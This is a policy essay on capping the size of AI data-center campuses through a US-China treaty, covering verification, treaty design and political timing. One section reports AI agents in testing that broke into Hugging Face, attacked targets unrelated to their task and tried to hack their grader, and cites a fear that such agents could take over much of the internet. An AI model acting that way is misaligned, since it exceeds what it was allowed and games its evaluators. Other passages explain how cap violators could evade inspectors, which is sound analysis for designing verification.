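An equal cap of 1 GW per site would give the United States three times as much computing capacity per site as China, without the treaty stating that ratio. A gigawatt supplies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents with recent Nvidia chips, but about 400,000 with the chips Huawei plans for Horinger. Both leaders could still tell their own public that they had signed an equal treaty. The gap would widen, though. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of their predecessors. On Epoch AI's projections for Hyperion, an American gigawatt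 would supply 2.3 million H100-equivalents by 2028, nearly six times the Chinese figure. China's negotiators would probably therefore ask for a review clause or a limit in computing capacity.

Gradual limits would spread out the American loss. A treaty might start with a standstill, then lower the cap to 1.5 million H100-equivalents in 2029, one million in 2031 and 500,000 in 2033. Owners replace their chips every three to six years anyway, so they could put the new ones in smaller buildings instead of emptying a campus early. China's room to grow would shrink while its chip production was catching up. This would be a large concession for China, which would have to accept a much larger American campus for several years in exchange for cuts that a future president might cancel. Each stage could depend on inspectors confirming the one before, so that if one country cancelled its cuts, the other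 would be free of its limits.

### What the two governments have agreed

Trump's stated position leaves very little room for a cap. He has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his preferred name for AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In September he said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reported. His administration has relied on a voluntary accord that he and six technology companies signed at the White House later that month. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, none of which limits the size of a campus.

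He has softened a little since the Democrats won the midterm elections. He said he was ready to work with them on safeguards, and he told the summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we have to watch it", although he also called the technology "almost completely good". He accepts safeguards only if the United States keeps its lead over China, and any facility cap below the size of the largest American site would reduce that lead.

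Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Washington in September to set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official statements of both governments, which are almost identical except for the dialogue's name. It is the Super Intelligence Dialogue in the American version and the China-U.S. AI Dialogue in the Chinese one.

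Bessent described the agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and discuss how to keep people in control of the technology. He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

Nine days later, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement, and most of what the public knows about it comes from Bessent's televised account. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a broader version of Xi's remarks from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which he told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it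 "remains under human control".

Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and he seems to be right. A rule that a person must approve a major military operation requires the same of both countries, regardless of which has more chips. The same is true of the incident channel and the comparison of testing methods. None of them raises the levels problem, which is probably a large part of why the governments could agree on them in a few months.

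The most prominent proposal by American and Chinese experts is similar. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published it in September after taking part in a security dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson wants people to keep sole authority over AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang wants a ban on AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of human control, and a military hotline. These ideas build on a principle that Xi and President Biden endorsed in 2024.

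The two governments have moved toward these proposals, so ideas from expert dialogues can evidently reach leaders. A facility cap would be a much harder subject for these dialogues. Talks on incidents and testing might still help prepare for one, because officials who learn to share information about accidents may find it easier to discuss limits later. But progress on hotlines is very weak evidence that either government would give up computing capacity, and Bessent insisted in the same interview that American AI companies had to keep their technological lead.

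Twenty countries have issued a joint statement on AI that neither the United States nor China signed. Countries without the largest campuses can agree among themselves, but at the end of November 2026 every campus above 500 MW was in the United States, so a cap at that level would cover none of them without US participation.

### More governments with a stake

Stargate UAE is the largest project outside the United States and China. The plans would give the UAE about two million H100-equivalents in early 2028, so a cap of one million would constrain a small state that now has nothing to lose. The UAE's ambitions depend on government backing and American consent to chip exports. McGuire estimates that the 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips the United States planned to sell it in 2025 had half the total processing power of the AI chips Huawei made in China that year.

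This gives the Emirati government a strong interest in opposing a cap, though it probably couldn't block one. It can't fill the campus without American chips, and if the US government accepted a cap, it would have strong reason to hold the UAE to it, since American companies would otherwise move their largest projects there. Such a move could be quick, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that projects in the UAE take about 22 months from approval to first operation, two months less than in the United States.

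Europe's public programme is much less advanced. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its AI Gigafactories, a plan to support large computing sites, but by mid-2026 nobody had started building one. Europe's publicly reported AI data centers together appeared to have less computing power than New Carlisle alone. France and Australia have plans for gigawatt sites, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect them at best to match what the leaders built years earlier.

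Governments that are behind would rank the possible agreements differently from the United States. A standstill would leave Europe with almost nothing, so European governments would probably resist it. A low cap with a rollback would make them give up only some plans, and it would bring the leading American companies down to a size that European companies could reach. But European governments' interests will change as they build. A French government with a finished gigawatt campus would have the same reason as Washington to refuse a 500 MW cap.

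Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to fast-track permits for each other's investments. They calculate that India would move from fifth to second in their ranking of locations if it shortened its construction times by a year. If their advice works, several more countries could have large campuses to protect by the early 2030s.

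## Do a few conspicuous sites mean fewer parties and easier verification?

Governments that distrust each other can still agree on a limit if each can check from outside that the others are complying, and a gigawatt campus is easy to check. Campuses of that size are also rare, so a high cap would bind few owners and might need few countries to sign. But both advantages depend on computing being concentrated in a few large sites, and a cap would give owners a reason to spread it across smaller ones.

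### What gives a large site away

Epoch AI's researchers recognise a data centre by its outdoor cooling equipment, which they also use to estimate its power, together with rows of diesel backup generators and a substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three. A big building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group. Commercial satellite images at 50 centimetres per pixel are usually sharp enough to show these features. They cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so even a small government could afford to photograph every known campus regularly.

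Owners of American sites also normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application shows how many generators they plan and how powerful each one is. The generators can often power the whole site, though this is less and less true of the largest sites.

Epoch AI's researchers found Amazon's campus in Mississippi after learning the county from a news report. They scanned satellite images of the county until they saw freshly cleared land, then recognised the buildings because Amazon had put up similar ones in Indiana. While studying Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't been looking for.

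Companies try to stay anonymous when they plan data centers. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, by Cleanview, which sells data on such projects, describes them as "famously secretive" and often registered to obscure holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC. This hides the owner's name but not the building, so inspectors can still check a site's size. They need the name only if the site has to be made smaller.

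The visible signs of a data center can differ outside the United States. In hot, dry countries such as the UAE, for example, owners may put substations indoors to control the temperature. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a data center in Ajman, UAE, and of xAI's first Memphis site with the companies' announcements, and found discrepancies at both. Treaty partners who relied on those announcements would therefore have made mistakes that they could have corrected with satellite images.

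### Where detection starts to fail

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection by satellite at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their evidence comes from a data center detection program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025. In a small sample, it found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit may be lower. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. They also don't report how many ordinary buildings the program mistook for data centers, which would matter a great deal to inspectors searching a whole country.

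Cooling needs make a limit in this region plausible. A 10 MW site fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so towers beside a small building look odd. A 1 MW site can use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A 100-kilowatt site fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioners.

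Electricity records are less useful, even for larger sites. A utility would notice a steady 10 MW load, but it could come from a smelter, paper mill or chemical plant, since these also run day and night. The United States also has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, the largest of which can use up to 500 MW.

The limits of satellite detection hardly matter for a high cap. Satellites start to miss sites at 10 MW, so anyone who broke a 500 MW cap would have to hide a site more than 50 times that size. A 10 MW cap, like the ceiling in *A Narrow Path*, would leave no margin.

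The figures also depend on nobody hiding anything. An owner could keep the load off the utility's records by generating power on site. If owners were actively hiding sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Scher and colleagues are more confident about the largest sites. They argue that power lines for a site with hundreds of thousands of chips are visible even in public images, and that burying them would take a long time and itself be visible. They would also have inspectors visit aluminium smelters to check that none had become a secret data center.

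Sales records provide another check. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these and leave about a million unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. If they were all H100s, they would amount to two-thirds of Colossus 2.

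Growth makes this problem worse. They estimate that about one chip in twenty would remain untraced. At that share, Nvidia's expected output for 2026 alone would add more than a million untraced chips. Better chips would also let a small site do more. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW for one Google campus in the third quarter of 2028, or about 2,300 per megawatt. At that ratio, a 10 MW site would hold 23,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the figure Koopmanschap and Barten use for a site of that size today.

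### What inspectors and meters would add

Seeing a building doesn't show which chips it holds or what they are doing. The Federation of American Scientists discusses an argument by the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips or the power they use. It concedes that the images can't show chips through a roof, and defends them mainly as a way to check construction and make broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI has estimated the capacity of each building at Google's Omaha site, but still labels its identification of the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative".

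Thermal images help a little with verification. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes an image by the company SatVu that shows which chillers and transformers are running. But the site mines cryptocurrency, and its equipment gives off heat just as an AI campus does, so heat alone may not show which kind of site it is.

How much this matters depends on the unit of the cap. If it is in megawatts, meters at the substation and on any on-site generators would settle most disputes. If it is in H100-equivalents, someone has to count chips. Outside estimates for Alibaba's Zhangbei campus changed drastically, but an inspector with access to the building could probably have settled the number in a day or two.

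Counting chips doesn't require new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that governments could start physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would visit, count the chips, and install cameras to check that none were removed. Owners might fear that foreign inspectors would steal trade secrets, but inspectors have monitored factories from outside before. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, inspectors stood at the gates of former missile factories, where they could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Inspectors could likewise count the racks of chips entering and leaving a campus.

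A limit on training runs would be harder to verify than a facility cap. Inspectors could ask companies to declare their work and then repeat samples of it, but this would need a data center that both sides trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. For example, an owner could divide a site into groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer customers' questions but couldn't efficiently combine their results in a large training run. Inspectors would only need to see the wiring, not anyone's code.

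Installing meters and restricting cables is much easier while a campus is under construction. Once it is running, a gigawatt site with a surplus of $12 billion a year loses about $33 million for each day it is idle. Scher and colleagues think most large data centers could be adapted, but chips would have to be moved out of any that inspectors couldn't secure. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, publishes guidelines for designing plants that are easy to inspect. A similar standard for campuses would cost little now and wouldn't require anyone to agree on a cap first. Each campus that opens without one will need more work later, although some of that work could be done when owners open the racks to replace the chips.

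Inspections would take few people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. If the United States and China each kept two at every site expected to exceed 500 MW in 2028, they would need about 50 people between them.

### Why small groups find it easier to cooperate

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups are better than large ones at providing things that benefit all their members. Each member of a group of two receives a much larger share of the benefit than a member of a group of a hundred, and is far more likely to notice if someone stops contributing.

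Kenneth Oye, a political scientist, applied similar reasoning to states in *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985). As the number of states grows, it becomes harder to find a bargain that suits them all, more likely that at least one will cheat, and harder to punish the cheat without hurting the others. The last two problems get worse even if every state sincerely wants the agreement.

The economist Scott Barrett studied treaties that can benefit even the states that stay out. No world government forces states to keep treaties, so in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) he looked for ones that no member would want to leave and no outsider would want to join.

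As a simplified example, suppose that ten similar countries could each restrain their AI companies at a cost of $100 billion, and that each country's restraint would reduce risks by an amount worth $40 billion to every one of the ten. A country acting alone would lose $60 billion, and two countries acting together would lose $20 billion each. Three would gain $20 billion each, because each would receive $120 billion in benefits at a cost of $100 billion.

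None of these three would leave, because the other two would then give up too and the leaver would lose its $20 billion. A fourth country could gain $60 billion by joining, but it already gets $120 billion from the others without paying anything. The treaty therefore stops at three members, although each of the ten countries would gain $300 billion if all took part.

If each country's restraint were worth only $12 billion to the others, the treaty would need nine members to be worthwhile, and each would gain just $8 billion. Barrett's result, as it is often summarised, is that self-enforcing treaties tend to be either small or shallow.

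Two countries would be enough for a facility cap if each gained more from both limiting their campuses than it lost by limiting its own. But in the climate example a country that stays out only gets cleaner air, while here it might also get the campuses. An American company that couldn't build a gigawatt site at home would have a strong reason to look for a country that hadn't signed.

Penalties for staying out can change the result. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, and Barrett considers this a main reason almost every country joined. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would deny AI chips to countries outside it. If losing access to chips cost the fourth country in the example $100 billion, it would gain $60 billion by joining and only $20 billion by staying out. The same calculation holds for the fifth country and every later one.

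Barrett's model also assumes that each country's restraint helps by the same amount. But many advocates of a cap believe that a single dangerous AI system, built anywhere, could cause a worldwide disaster. On that view, restraint by nine countries does little good if the tenth goes ahead, so it makes no sense to stay out and benefit from the others' efforts. Each government would be willing to join if it were sure that all the others would comply, so trust in inspections would matter more than the penalty for staying out. A government that sees AI mainly as a source of income and military power will behave more like the countries in Barrett's model.

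### Which governments have to agree

The number of parties a cap needs depends on how many countries could host a site above it, whether or not they do now. China has no campus above 500 MW, but no American government would sign a cap at that level without China, because China could build one.

Companies don't add to the number of parties, because their governments can order them to comply. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the 1998 law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American businesses and the Clean Air Act amendments that carried out the Montreal Protocol. The Constitution would require the government to pay compensation if it seized private property. The five companies with campuses above 500 MW are therefore a domestic political problem, possibly a large one, but China would have to negotiate only with Washington.

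American law also applies to some sites abroad, such as Stargate UAE, through the export licences for their chips. This wouldn't work for a campus full of Huawei chips, where Beijing would have the leverage.

A treaty that relied on tracking chips would need a few more governments to take part. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies produce all the fast memory. Taiwan's position is awkward because China doesn't recognise its government. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan, which isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

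Scher and Thiergart argue that keeping chips concentrated, for example through export controls, reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, each with a veto, and other states could join the treaty without gaining that power. This would make decisions easier, but it might annoy middle-sized countries that stood to lose campuses.

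Electricity is the main reason to expect few host countries. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that 30 GW would be about 5 percent of average US grid load and 2.5 percent of China's, but 90 percent of Britain's. Few countries could power ten giant campuses, but more could power one, since a single gigawatt is only about 3 percent of Britain's load. Owners can also generate their own power, as Oracle does with gas turbines at Stargate Abilene, so a small country with money and cheap gas can host a site that its grid couldn't supply.

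More countries are starting to host AI campuses, and more will have sites above 100 MW than above 500 MW. The argument that a cap would need only a few parties is therefore much weaker for a low cap than for a high one.

A cap might also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that improved methods cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year. To keep limiting the same abilities, a 1 GW cap would have to drop to about 110 MW after two years and 12 MW after four, even if chips did not improve. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers of all kinds above 10 MW. An agreement that at first needed only two indispensable governments could end up requiring inspections in dozens of countries, at sites small enough that satellite monitoring starts to miss them.

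Scher and colleagues propose slowing this decline by restricting research into better methods. That would be far more intrusive than limiting buildings, and it is hard to imagine governments accepting it just to protect a facility cap.

### Outsiders and the right to leave

Some countries would probably stay out, at least at first. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers an agreement signed by China and the members of NATO, and asks how much notice a signatory should have to give before leaving. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has been far behind but obtains enough chips to reach the treaty's limit and begins to build a site for them. The notice period would have to be short enough for the signatories to leave in time to stay ahead.

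Finke recommends a notice period of four months, based on construction times. The fastest plan for a gigawatt site takes 12 months, but the fastest completed large project took about four. A four-month period would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that other researchers had compared. His treaty limits training runs instead of sites, but the reasoning applies to both because it depends on how quickly somebody can build a large site.

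Large sites give the signatories early warning. Satellites could see an outsider clearing land for a gigawatt campus about a year before it opened, and signatories could give notice of withdrawal as soon as they saw it. Leaving would also be slow. A country that waited out its four-month notice period and then took 12 months to build would have its new gigawatt site 16 months after announcing its withdrawal. If it began building earlier, satellites would see the construction.

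The four-month project was almost certainly xAI's original Colossus in Memphis, which the company installed in a former appliance factory. Converting an existing building involves no land clearing and much less visible work. Filling empty halls at an oversized campus would be even quicker. If a rollback made an owner move half its chips to other sites but left the buildings and the grid connection in place, the owner could perhaps bring the chips back within weeks. Drafters who wanted a long warning would also have to make owners dismantle the surplus power and cooling equipment, which would make compliance more expensive.

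A short notice period reassures countries that fear being stuck in a treaty while others overtake them, but it worries the remaining parties, who have only four months to react. Omitting a withdrawal clause wouldn't necessarily stop a country from leaving. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may sometimes withdraw after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories could count as one.

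### Splitting one campus into many

The most serious objection is that campuses are conspicuous today because no rule makes size a disadvantage. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to do large training runs at a few big data centers as long as there are no restrictions, but they expect violators of a ban on such runs to spread them secretly over many smaller sites. Researchers can easily find the largest campuses now, but that is therefore weak evidence that they could easily find violations of a cap.

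The table shows how many sites it would take to house the 1,246 MW of Colossus 2 under different caps, and whether outsiders could expect to find each one.

| Cap on IT power | Sites needed | Could outsiders find each site? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 2 | Yes |
| 500 MW | 3 | Yes |
| 100 MW | 13 | Usually |
| 10 MW | 125 | At the limit of detection |
| 1 MW | 1,246 | Probably not |

Splitting a campus into smaller sites is expensive because each site needs its own land and grid connection, though a small connection may be easier to get than a huge one. But a simple facility cap would allow it. Under a 100 MW cap, a company could openly build 13 sites just below the limit and connect them with fibre, and inspectors would find no violation. If developers can train one model across all 13, the cap would delay them and raise their costs without preventing much.

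The usual reply is to count linked sites as one. Scher and colleagues already define a cluster this way for their limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work together. They also forbid owners from splitting up chips to avoid the rules. Under a facility cap, this definition would count the 13 sites as one site of more than a gigawatt.

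The 25-gigabit figure suits small clusters, since it is faster than the internet connections of homes and ordinary offices, but it is too low for large sites. Two big data centers owned by the same cloud company may exchange much more than that just by copying customers' files, so a strict reading would count most of the industry as a few enormous sites. Drafters would need a higher figure, but that would allow some training to be split between data centers that count as separate sites.

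Suppose a model has two trillion weights and each site must send a 16-bit update for every weight after each training step, once a minute. That is 32 trillion bits per minute, or about 530 gigabits per second, which would stand out on an ordinary link between two data centers. Researchers have developed methods that let each site train on its own for hundreds of steps between exchanges, though this makes training somewhat less efficient. With one exchange every 500 steps, the same model would need only about 1 gigabit per second, which is far below the limit and hard to distinguish from normal traffic. A limit on bandwidth could therefore catch companies that were only moving files and miss one that was training a very large model.

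The last part of the definition, whether the sites work together, avoids this problem but requires inspectors to know what the chips are doing. A facility cap would then lose the simplicity that made it attractive compared with a limit on training runs. Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments may have to monitor data centers with as few as 5,000 chips, because several such centers could carry out a large run together. If the sites were in two countries, monitoring them would require both governments to cooperate, and somebody would have to decide which government had broken the rule.

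Scher and Thiergart would therefore focus on chips instead of buildings. Inspectors who know where each chip went after it left the factory don't have to search for secret data centers, and a company that bought a million chips would have to account for them however many sites it used. Tracking would work best for new chips. It wouldn't find the million or so whose owners are already unknown. Their holders could split them among a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each, which satellites could easily miss.

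The objection is weaker against a high cap. A 500 MW limit would split Colossus 2 into three sites, each larger than any in China today, and inspectors could check the cables at all of them. The rule would still allow training across the three unless the treaty counted them together, but neither side would have much difficulty finding them. A 10 MW limit would split the campus into 125 sites, each small enough to fit into a building of 2,000 square metres, and inspectors would have to check the cables at every one.

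## Would a cap adopted after visible harm have more support than an early one?

One reason to agree on a cap early is that rollback costs, the gap between American and Chinese sites, and the stock of untraced chips all grow over time. The political case for waiting is that governments seldom accept an expensive rule against a harm nobody has seen. So far, it is hard to name any harm that a 1.2 GW campus has caused and two 600 MW campuses would not have.

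The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Governments can change a new technology cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, workers and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma.

One of his examples was the motor car. Early in the twentieth century, a British Royal Commission decided that the worst effect of cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The dust was a real nuisance, and road builders could deal with it. Nobody could have predicted with much confidence what cars would do to cities or the air, and by the time the evidence came in, whole economies were built around driving.

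The cost of changing AI campuses is rising much faster than the cost of changing cars did. If sites were limited to 1 GW, moving the excess chips to smaller sites would cost more than ten times as much in late 2028 as in late 2026.

Collingridge wanted governments to prefer technologies that they could correct cheaply after a mistake, and he didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. In *The Management of Scale* (1992), he described hard-to-correct technologies as having large units, long construction times, high capital costs and a dependence on special infrastructure. A gigawatt campus fits that description, except that it takes only one to three years to build.

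Governments have a reason to adopt a cap early even if nobody yet knows what the harm will be. If they adopt a 1 GW limit in 2027 and it turns out to be pointless, they can lift it, and owners get their larger sites a year or two late. If they adopt nothing and a limit turns out to be necessary, they have to empty campuses that may be earning $12 billion a year. Capping too early looks like the smaller mistake, unless a two-year delay matters a great deal. A government that thinks it is in a race will say the delay does matter, because a lost lead may be as hard to recover as a sunk investment.

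### What a shock can do

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington to learn why governments suddenly act on problems they have ignored for years. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that change becomes likely when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favorable political mood come together. A disaster can make people recognise the problem, and Kingdon called such disasters focusing events, but he found that one rarely achieves much alone. It has more effect if people already suspected something was wrong, or if similar disasters follow.

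Thomas Birkland tested the idea on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes concentrated harm or shows signs of worse harm to come, and that officials and the public learn about at the same time. Earthquakes led to more policy debate than hurricanes, partly because seismologists and engineers had organised and had proposals ready.

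A visible disaster can quickly end a legislative deadlock. The US Congress had argued for about 14 years over an oil spill law when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months later. It required new tankers to have double hulls, but even then Congress gave owners until as late as 2015 to retire old tankers without them.

The public is worried and many researchers are organised, but advocates of a facility cap have hardly any text on site size that officials could use immediately after a disaster, because most published thresholds apply to other things.

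### Treaties before and after the harm

Of the seven agreements in the table, governments negotiated the first four after a harm or an alarming discovery, and the last three before anyone had suffered the harm in question on any scale.

| Agreement | What came before it | Time to agreement | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on safety at sea, January 1914 | *Titanic* sank, April 1912 | 21 months | Required lifeboats, radio watches and an ice patrol |
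| Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | Fallout from a US test injured Japanese fishermen, March 1954 | 9 years 5 months | Banned nuclear tests except underground |
| Nuclear accident conventions, September 1986 | Chernobyl, April 1986 | 5 months | Required states to report accidents and set terms for assistance |
| Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | Report of the ozone hole, May 1985 | 28 months | Froze CFC use, then halved it |
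| Outer Space Treaty, January 1967 | No harm | – | Banned nuclear weapons in orbit |
| Seabed Treaty, February 1971 | No harm | – | Banned nuclear weapons on the ocean floor |
| Blinding-laser protocol, October 1995 | No large-scale harm | – | Banned lasers designed to blind people permanently |

The Chernobyl conventions were agreed quickly because they were modest and much of their text already existed. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, and experts turned them into treaties over the summer of 1986. Neither treaty limited any reactor. The other three reactors at Chernobyl went back into service, and the last one closed in December 2000, after Western governments had promised money.

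The Montreal Protocol did limit something valuable, but it was less clearly a response to harm than it looks. Chemists had warned about CFCs in 1974, and governments had signed a framework treaty two months before British scientists reported the ozone hole. When negotiators agreed on the protocol, scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole, and nobody could point to victims. An alarming measurement was enough to get agreement, with help from companies such as DuPont that had their own reasons to want an international rule. The protocol also let some countries count factories already under construction, a concession to the Soviet Union that is a useful precedent for half-built campuses.

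If the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, it would grow about 1.6-fold during five months of talks and 16-fold during 28. A cap set at the size of the largest site on the day of the accident would then require the largest site to shrink by about 40 percent after five months, or 94 percent after 28. The 94 percent figure is probably far too high, because companies' plans for 2028 would only about double today's record. Even that growth would mean cutting the largest site in half to meet the cap.

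In the treaties agreed before any harm, governments gave up something they didn't have and hardly wanted. Both superpowers had missiles that worked better than bombs in orbit, and submarines that were more useful than warheads fixed to the seabed. Blinding lasers were a less clear case, because several armies were developing them and a Chinese manufacturer had one on sale. But the Red Cross had spent years describing what they would do to soldiers' eyes, and generals had other ways to win battles.

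The only AI cap that would resemble the early treaties is one set well above every campus that exists or is under construction, for instance at 5 GW. No owner would have to shrink a campus, since every known project is less than half that size. Such a cap would not constrain anyone at first, and it would be hard to agree if developers thought that a 5 GW site would give them a decisive advantage.

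A list of treaties also leaves out disasters that led to no treaty. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Governments took until 1993 to agree on a labour convention about major industrial accidents, and only about 20 have ratified it.

### What the incidents of 2026 produced

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He accepts that nobody was hurt and that the damage was small, but he worries that a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is a focusing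 event by Birkland's definition because it revealed the possibility of something worse.

Most of the responses came from the companies. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, from employees of AI companies, called on governments to "pace" the most advanced AI development. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He said pacing did not mean halting training.

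Two further proposals appeared on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a five-part law and repeated that pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable". The law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Regulators could also block the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards.

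Anthropic had by then delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, so it is a poor example of harm leading to restraint. He had, however, cited the Hugging Face breach as one of his two reasons for wanting a slower pace.

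OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can still monitor what a model is doing. The essay doesn't mention data centers.

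None of these proposals contains a facility cap. The companies behind them own or rent the largest campuses, so they might prefer rules about models. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting these companies set the pace at all, and points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar don't run campuses, but their bill doesn't contain a facility cap either. It would outlaw superintelligent AI regardless of the size of the facility used to build it.

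Governments moved fastest on sharing information. Two months after the breach, the United States and China agreed on a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, though nobody has shown that the breach caused this. The agreement resembles the conventions adopted five months after Chernobyl, which required countries to report nuclear accidents. Neither limited the facilities themselves.

Amodei gives one argument for waiting. He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from such weak models, whereas they can learn from current ones what can go wrong. This is the part of Collingridge's dilemma about knowing too little early on. It is fairly convincing for rules about models but less so for a facility cap, since researchers learn little about how large a site should be by studying misbehaving agents.

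### Did the public change its mind?

Polls don't show a jump in concern about AI after the summer's incidents, which suggests that the incidents didn't shock the public. In February 2026, 63 percent of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In May, YouGov (2026) found 71 percent. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64 percent said "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The questions differed, and Pew let people answer "not sure", which 16 percent did, so the polls could have missed a small change but probably not a large one.

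Agreement between the parties may have weakened. In late May, 66 percent of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In October, only about half of Republicans said so in an AP-NORC poll, compared with three-quarters of Democrats. President Trump dismissed the warnings during part of that period, and some of his supporters may have followed him, but the polls' different wording could also explain the drop among Republicans.

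More encouragingly, about 8 in 10 adults in the same October poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China. Voters seem to care less about that competition than their government does. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that an ABC News/*Washington Post*/Ipsos poll the same month found that 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33 percent a high risk of human extinction.

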